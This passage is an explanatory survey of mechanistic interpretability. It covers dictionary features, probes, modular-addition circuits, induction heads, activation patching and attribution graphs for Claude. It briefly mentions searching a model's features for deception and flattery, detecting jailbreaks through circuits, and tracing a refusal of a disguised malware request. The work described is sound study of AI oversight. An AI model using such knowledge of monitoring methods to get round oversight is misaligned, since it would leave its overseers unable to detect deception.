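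When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they clamped the code-error feature to a high value, Claude responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they clamped the same feature to a large negative value, Claude responded to a faulty program with the result the program would have produced without the fault. They also clamped the addition feature while asking what a program that multiplied 1 by 2 would print. Claude answered 3 and explained that the program returned the sum.

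The check is some evidence that the names are right, because the researchers had named each item from texts in which it was active, and then tested the name by switching the item on where it had been inactive. A wrong name would probably have led to a wrong prediction. But five or ten times the highest natural value is far outside the normal range. Steering at that strength shows that a direction can push the output a certain way, but gives little evidence of how much the item contributes at ordinary strength, which ablation measures better.

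Steering also can't show that an item is active every time its concept is present. A tester who wants to use an item as an alarm needs to know this, and also whether the concept is present when the item is active. Templeton and colleagues measured the latter by having another Claude model grade about 1,000 cases for each of a few items, and the strong activations nearly always fitted the item's name. They found it much harder to measure how often an item misses its concept, because that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

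### What the dictionary leaves out

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer their 4,096-item dictionary captured by putting the reconstructed activations back into the model. This worsened the model's predictions by 21% as much as setting the whole layer to zero did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 items, recovered 94.5%. Templeton and colleagues used a different measure for Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

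Bricken and colleagues expect that explaining the remainder would require many rare items. If so, rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from the dictionary, and a concept's absence from it is weak evidence that the model lacks that concept.

The list of items also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 512 items, Bricken and colleagues found one for Base64 text. With 4,096 they found three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to Base64 that decodes into readable text. With 16,384 items there were many more. This is called feature splitting. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred items that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

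Bricken and colleagues compare dictionary size to magnification, with a small dictionary summarising what a large one shows in detail. On this view, splitting does little harm to research, but it is more of a problem for someone who wants to rely on one item. For example, the Arabic item was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a second Arabic item was active instead. An alarm attached only to the first item would have missed every such case.

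### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether autoencoders do badly on networks that have learned nothing, as they should if the items reveal what a network has learned. They took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained autoencoders on the results. A language model then described each item, and they scored how well the description identified the tokens that activated it. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

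A random network preserves much of the structure in its input. Text consists of distinct tokens, each of which is rare, and random layers do not erase this, so items in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained networks, items in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. Bricken and colleagues had seen much the same when they shuffled the weights of their small model and found that the items that made sense were mostly for single tokens. The autoencoders therefore found real structure in both kinds of network, but an item for the token "span" can score as well as an item for errors in code. The result may not hold outside language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

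Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced randomness into the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the directions the autoencoders found were common ones.

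The artificial data were more crowded than real activations tend to be, with one active direction for every five dimensions. The task was still possible, since TopK found 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 under the same condition. A method can therefore reconstruct the data well while finding almost any share of the true directions.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained three versions of an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In each version, they froze or restricted one part that had been set to random values. They froze the dictionary's directions in the first version and the encoder's directions in the second. In the third, they let the dictionary's directions move, but only within about 37 degrees of where they began.

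| Test | Fully trained | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the items | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters for steering because it shows that an autoencoder can pass a causal test even when one part was never trained or could barely change during training. The comparison shows that the usual scores barely reflect what training the whole autoencoder adds, so a high score is not enough to show that a dictionary is good. It does not show that full training adds nothing, because the frozen versions were not wholly random. Each trained its remaining parts on 500 million tokens, and a direction that has turned by 37 degrees has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to where it started.

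### Comparisons with plain probes

A more practical test is whether a dictionary helps with a task people want done. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing, partly because it seemed likely to favour dictionaries. For each task, they picked the items whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic probe on those instead of on the raw activations. If the items correspond to concepts, a probe trained on 16 of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data than one trained on thousands of raw activations.

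The dictionary probes rarely did better than ordinary ones, winning on only 2.2% of the datasets in a direct comparison. The researchers also tested choosing, from several methods, whichever did best on a validation set. Adding dictionary probes to the options made the average result slightly worse. They repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples and with very uneven proportions of "yes" and "no", and dictionary probes brought no average improvement. Nor did dictionary probes help in a direct comparison with ordinary probes when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

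Dictionary probes also often performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single item described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English text but would have misled anyone who relied on it in a multilingual system.

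An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for dictionaries on a single dataset. It used each item's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the earlier study's approach on 60 of their datasets, the dictionaries' share of wins rose to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probes combine tokens too, by learning which ones to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing dictionaries with probes that lacked a good way of combining tokens.

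*SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeats the comparison on artificial activations, where the true features are known. It measures F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. Logistic probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, and the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The probes had an advantage because they trained on the correct labels, while the autoencoder had none when it built its dictionary. But anyone who can label examples of a known property has the same advantage when monitoring for it, so the evidence from both years favours starting with a plain probe in that case.

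The items may still be meaningful, since Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve probes only a little. A dictionary may instead be useful for showing people things they had not thought to label.

### What people use dictionaries for

Most published uses are exploratory. Templeton and colleagues searched Claude's items for ones connected with deception, bias, flattery and security flaws, and found examples of each. They warn against reading much into this, because a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar. Researchers can browse ready-made dictionaries for some open models, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma models, without training an autoencoder. The website Neuronpedia hosts descriptions of the items in these dictionaries, but the descriptions need checking, because one item that picked out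 Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Kantamneni and colleagues list a few cases in which dictionaries were useful in practice, such as finding and removing a bias in a classifier, but each study covers a single example and some have weak baselines. Their own best case uses CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One dictionary item appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activity often didn't match the labels. On inspection, many of the sentences in dispute were in fact ungrammatical. The votes of three large language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from about a quarter of the labels.

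The researchers found the same kind of mistake with an ordinary probe once they thought to look. The probe and the single autoencoder item were about equally accurate on the whole sample, but the single item was clearly more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This is probably because the probe was trained on the faulty labels and the autoencoder was not.

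## Reading an algorithm from the weights of a small network

Probes and dictionaries show what a network represents at some point in its computation, but not how it gets from there to an answer. In a few small networks, researchers have worked out nearly all the steps. The best-known case, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. It gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so for 100 and 20 the answer is 7. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing.

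### Adding numbers as angles

Adding angles on a 12-hour clock is a way to add modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees further round than the last, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 480 degrees, a full turn plus 120 degrees, which is the position of 4. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer, since 9 + 7 = 16 and 16 − 12 = 4.

The network does much the same, but it stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and the sine. Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. The trigonometric addition formulas do:

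cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the clock, 9 has the coordinates (0, −1) and 7 has (−0.87, −0.5). The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The point (−0.5, 0.87) is at 120 degrees, the position of 4.

The network then has to score every possible answer. A candidate at angle γ scores the cosine of the gap between its angle and the sum:

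score = cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match. A candidate's angle γ never changes, so cos γ and sin γ can be fixed weights, and this step is a weighted sum.

One circle leaves little margin for error. On the clock, 3 and 5 score 0.87, and on a circle with 113 positions the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network therefore does the calculation on several circles at once and adds the scores. On a second clock, where each hour is 150 degrees further round than the last, 3 and 5 would be nearly opposite 4.

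| Candidate | First clock | Second clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 or 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 11 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

The frequency of a circle, *k*, is the number of turns it takes to fit all the numbers on it. The number *a* sits at an angle of 360° × *k* × *a* / 113. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These values are not special. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler network and concludes that its random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up with.

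### The evidence for the algorithm

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding weights, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those six. If the weights had no periodic pattern, their strength would have been spread across all 56.

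They then examined the weights from the neurons to the scores. Ten patterns, the cosine and sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights almost exactly. Each pattern corresponds to one direction in the neurons' activations. Along each direction, the activations followed the cosine or sine of the *sum* of the inputs, as the addition formulas require, and this accounted for 93–98% of the variance.

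Ablation showed that the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the scores greatly increased the loss, or error. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, whereas it should have increased the loss if the network had also relied on a mechanism the researchers had missed. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

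The account also explained an odd feature of the training, called grokking. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network from different stages of training and ran two tests on each. In one, they kept only the five key frequencies. In the other, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs.

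Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's ordinary test results barely changed, but its performance with only the key frequencies began to improve, and its performance without them got worse. It was already building the circle algorithm while its behaviour still looked like memorisation. Its test results improved abruptly later, as weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

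A tester would value such an early sign of a change in behaviour, but these measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the improvement would come.

### A different algorithm for the same task

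In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one added angles as described above, a method they called the Clock. In another, they fixed the attention to be the same for every token. This network also placed numbers on circles but used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 7 is at 240 degrees, and the midpoint between 1 and 3 is at 60 degrees. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on that line, so the network only needs to identify the line. This requires only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs,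 which attention makes possible.

The drawback is that some midpoints carry no information. The midpoint between 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 10 and 4, though the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 2. The formula for the score has an extra factor that reflects this:

Pizza score = |cos((α − β) / 2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

The factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the Pizza network's circles, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

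On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who tried only the Clock formula might have taken that 75% as fair support for the wrong description. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem with artificial scores, where each type of formula explains 81% of the variance in data made with the other. Telling the two apart requires a test for which they predict different results, such as whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs.

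These results also limit what we can infer about one network from another. A fairly small change in design produced a different algorithm with different weak points, and Zhong and colleagues found other networks that used no circles at all. The algorithms may still be related. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends this line of work to modular multiplication, cites a 2025 proposal that treats all the known addition algorithms as versions of one scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. But predicting which inputs a network will get wrong requires the more detailed description, in which the Clock and the Pizza differ.

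The circles are more widespread. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them, along with the same addition formulas, in an image generator that added numbers shown as pictures. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar features in large language models doing arithmetic.

Nanda's and Zhong's groups established what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons did the calculation in between. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for the Pizza. The midpoint between 9 and 7 is at 240 degrees, half of 480, so the neurons have to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most to midpoints in one direction, and that its outgoing weights correspond to twice that angle. The neurons' preferred directions are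 spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral, just as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The integral equals ⅔ cos(α + β − γ), which is the score the algorithm needs, apart from the extra factor. The pattern also held in another 150 transformers.

### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

Attention heads need a method of their own. Besides W_V and W_O, which determine what it copies, each head has two matrices, W_Q and W_K, that determine where it looks. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position *i* by W_Q to get a "query", and the stream at each position *j* that it could look at by W_K to get a "key". It then measures how well they match:

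matchᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

A function called softmax turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1. These are the attention values Aᵢⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues found attention heads much easier to interpret when they multiplied the weight matrices in pairs. The QK product, W_QᵀW_K, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV product, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from them. The separate matrices can be misleading because doubling every weight in W_Q and halving every weight in W_K would change all the queries and keys without changing the head's behavior.

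In a transformer with one attention layer and no neurons, one can extend both products to the tokens themselves. The QK table shows how strongly each token attends to every other token, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but parts of it can explain errors. One kind of head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word attends to "keep".

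With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "The cat" again, where induction heads make "sat" more likely to come next. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a record of it to the stream, so the position of "sat" holds a record of "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's QK product matches the current token against these records and finds the one at "sat". Its OV product then raises the score for "sat", the token at that position.

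Elhage and colleagues checked both halves of this account in the weights. The induction heads' QK products favoured matches between identical tokens, and their OV products tended to raise the score of the token being copied. The researchers also gave the model a random series of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is no help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

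Induction heads also matter in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all of them in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters reduced the models' predictions of artificial sequences to chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so other parts must have contributed. The evidence that these heads matter is stronger than the evidence for any exact description of them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* acknowledges that the original definition was vague and covered a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

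In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) partly explain how induction heads form. They studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and proved that training moves its weights within a space of only 19 dimensions. In experiments, they found that 3 of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

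Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a network's weights to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. Most formal verification of networks instead works from the architecture and proves that small changes to a given input won't alter the answer.

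Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks got 99.92% of inputs right on average. The QK product showed that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of the number it is attending from. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The OV product copies the number the head attends to, so the network attends mostly to the largest number and outputs it.

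There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check one by one. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average of the numbers it sees. If the network is right on certain simple inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that combine them. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three numbers. They use more of the explanation, for instance that attention depends mainly on the size of the number, and assume the worst about whatever it leaves out.

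| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, roughly | Growth in work if the range of numbers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 32 times |
| Check only the simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million | 8 times |
| Avoid going through sets of three | 70.2% | 2 million | 4 times |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the work of the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third lowers it by much more. The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row, and a lower figure only means that the proof ruled out fewer possible errors. With further approximations, the guarantee fell to 28%, and some variants proved almost nothing.

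Much of the loss comes from small irregularities in the weights. A simplified description of a matrix is always slightly wrong. In the real network these errors don't build up much, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why, so their proofs had to assume that the errors combined in the most damaging way. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the QK table separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. Among networks given the same type of proof, the guarantee tended to be higher when the explanation was more faithful, meaning that a single pattern described the QK table more closely.

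Proofs of this kind can also help settle disagreements about how a network works. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either. They found structure in the weights that both explanations had missed. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in a third of the time it took to check every input.

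Wu and colleagues designed the program that computes the guarantee so that its lower bound is valid whatever explanation they give it. A wrong explanation can only make the bound weaker. This is an advantage over a measure such as explained variance, on which the wrong formula for the Pizza network scored 75%.

### Why large networks are harder

The networks in these proofs perform tasks with exact right answers and a complete list of possible inputs. Gross and colleagues' method can cover any aspect of performance that can be specified formally, but a good summary or a correctly identified vehicle is much harder to specify than the largest of four numbers. The inputs are also a problem, because a proof about average accuracy has to assume how often each one occurs.

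The work also took a great deal of human effort, as Nanda and colleagues did much of their analysis by hand. Their measures of progress apply only to small networks on that one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck in extending them to larger models.

Large networks contain more of the parts that are hardest to explain. Elhage and colleagues point out that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Since many attention heads interact with those layers, the QK and OV products alone can explain less than the remaining third. Small errors can also combine with every extra layer, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors stay small.

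Size is only one source of difficulty. The modular addition network has roughly 230,000 weights, calculated from its dimensions, but a few repeated wave patterns describe most of what they do. *AlgZoo*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully explained. By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation must let someone estimate the network's loss from its mechanism. Of the three networks the post works through, ARC fully understands the smallest but not the largest. ARC argues that fully explaining a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can do the same for a language model with billions.

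## Tracing how a language model reaches an answer

Nobody has explained a whole language model as fully as the small network that adds numbers. Researchers usually pick one thing a model does, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and trace which parts of the model produce the answer. Their basic tool is activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input.

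### Copying an activation from one run to another

A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to find where the model handles the landmark. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, but replaces some of the activations, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved ones, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activations carry information that distinguishes the landmarks. Repeating this for each layer and token position shows where that information is.

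Researchers often measure the movement by comparing the scores of the two answers. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 points in the Colosseum run and trails by 4 in the Louvre run. If "Rome" trails by 2 after the copy, the score difference has shifted by 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75%.

Setting the same activations to zero would also remove any information they carry about the language or the kind of fact, which the two sentences share. The choice of the other sentence therefore determines what the experiment can find. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show which activations carry information about the language. The experiment cannot detect components that treat both sentences alike.

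Researchers can copy activations in either direction between a run that gives the expected answer and one that doesn't. Copying from the first run into the second shows which activations are enough to restore the answer. Copying from the second into the first shows which ones the model needs to keep it. The two directions can give different results, as with the neuron that detects wheels and windows.

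| The neuron fires when | Restoring one input where both were absent | Removing one input where both were present |
|---|---|---|
| Both are present | No effect | It stops firing |
| Either is present | It starts firing | No effect |

Testing which parts of a model restore an answer can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because that output already includes the head's contribution, so someone who ran only this test would overlook the head.

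### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 points.

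They worked backwards from the output with a variant called path patching, which changes only what one component passes directly to another. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. They arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 1.1% of all the combinations of head and token position. It works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first one, or to the word after it, and record that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before.
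2. At the final "to", other heads pick up this record and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the label "name mover" by calculating what each of these three heads would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other parts of the circuit were less expected. Some of the heads in the first step are induction heads, which here pass on a position instead of continuing a repeated sequence. Two more heads lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

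When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the average lead fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of the copying compensated.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They call this test faithfulness, though it compares only performance, not the underlying computation. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came even closer, within 0.1 points of the full model, although the model can use those heads.

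A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. The simpler circuit failed this test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. The 26-head circuit passed, but when they searched for the sets that would cause the greatest disagreement, the worst one left the circuit and the model 3.09 points apart, almost as much as the original lead, so the circuit is incomplete. It also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing all but the first made the model unable to do the task, but Wang and colleagues didn't investigate what these layers contribute.

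The account did predict a weakness. If the model rejects a name because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model choose wrongly more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. A tester could use this kind of prediction, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

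Patching every connection separately is slow. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an approximation that estimates the effect of all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how to change each weight:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_destination) · ∂m/∂a

Here *a* is an activation and *m* is the measure of the answer. The estimate assumes that *m* changes linearly with *a*, so it can be wrong where the network is strongly nonlinear. For ordinary patching, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusions could depend on the measure and on how the prompt was altered.

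### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, bring the MLP layers into the account by replacing them with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to compute an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reproducing activations. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each item reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

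aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹ˡa¹ + D²ˡa² + … + Dˡˡaˡ

xˡ is the residual stream at layer *l*, aˡ lists the strengths of that layer's items, and ŷˡ is the imitation of the MLP output. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but adds up the squared error over all layers.

When 10 million items replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an "error node" at every layer and token, which corrects whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention values, and the factors by which the model rescales the stream, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives the original's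 output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

With those values fixed, each item's total before its threshold is a plain sum of contributions. Each contribution is the strength of an earlier item multiplied by a weight. Suppose an item that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" item with strength 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" item with strength 3 and weight 1, and an error node that contributes −0.5:

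4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 − 0.5 = 4.5

An attribution graph displays all of these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active items, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ignoring signs, the three contributions above make up 36%, 55% and 9% of the item's input. A program calculates such shares throughout the graph, multiplies them along every path to the output and adds the products. It then removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence. Ameisen and colleagues report how much pruning reduces completeness for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for without error nodes.

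| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person then names the remaining items and groups those that play the same role. In another acronym prompt, for example, three items responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million items. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first.

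In the graph, "Dallas" items activate "Texas" items, and "capital" items activate "say a capital" items. Both paths lead to items that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the substitute combines a two-step inference with a shortcut. To test whether Claude does the same, Lindsey and colleagues changed the strengths of these groups in the original model.

| Intervention | Result |
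|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing. The California items came from a prompt about Oakland, and the test prompt still said "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento". The procedure partly guarantees the other results because it holds earlier layers at their altered values, which forces items in those layers to change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the effect on the model's answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)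 similarly calls the graph a hypothesis that becomes a finding only after an intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement, and the published cases come from that successful quarter. They say that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

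### Where the graphs fall short

Some failures come from the error nodes, which have no inputs, so a path can't be traced back past one. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Methods that build circuits from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one such method, in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

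Fixing the attention values also hides why the model attends to one part of a text rather than another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head leads the model to continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to an item that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

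The graphs also omit inactive items, though a model may give an answer because an item was kept inactive. For example, Claude has "can't answer" items that familiar names suppress, so explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why those items were inactive.

Even when a graph identifies a mechanism, its predictions are approximate. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one item's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first item. When they made the same changes in the substitute and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged substantially over many layers.

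In one of their addition experiments, Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a path for the last digit with others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the items for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the items for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

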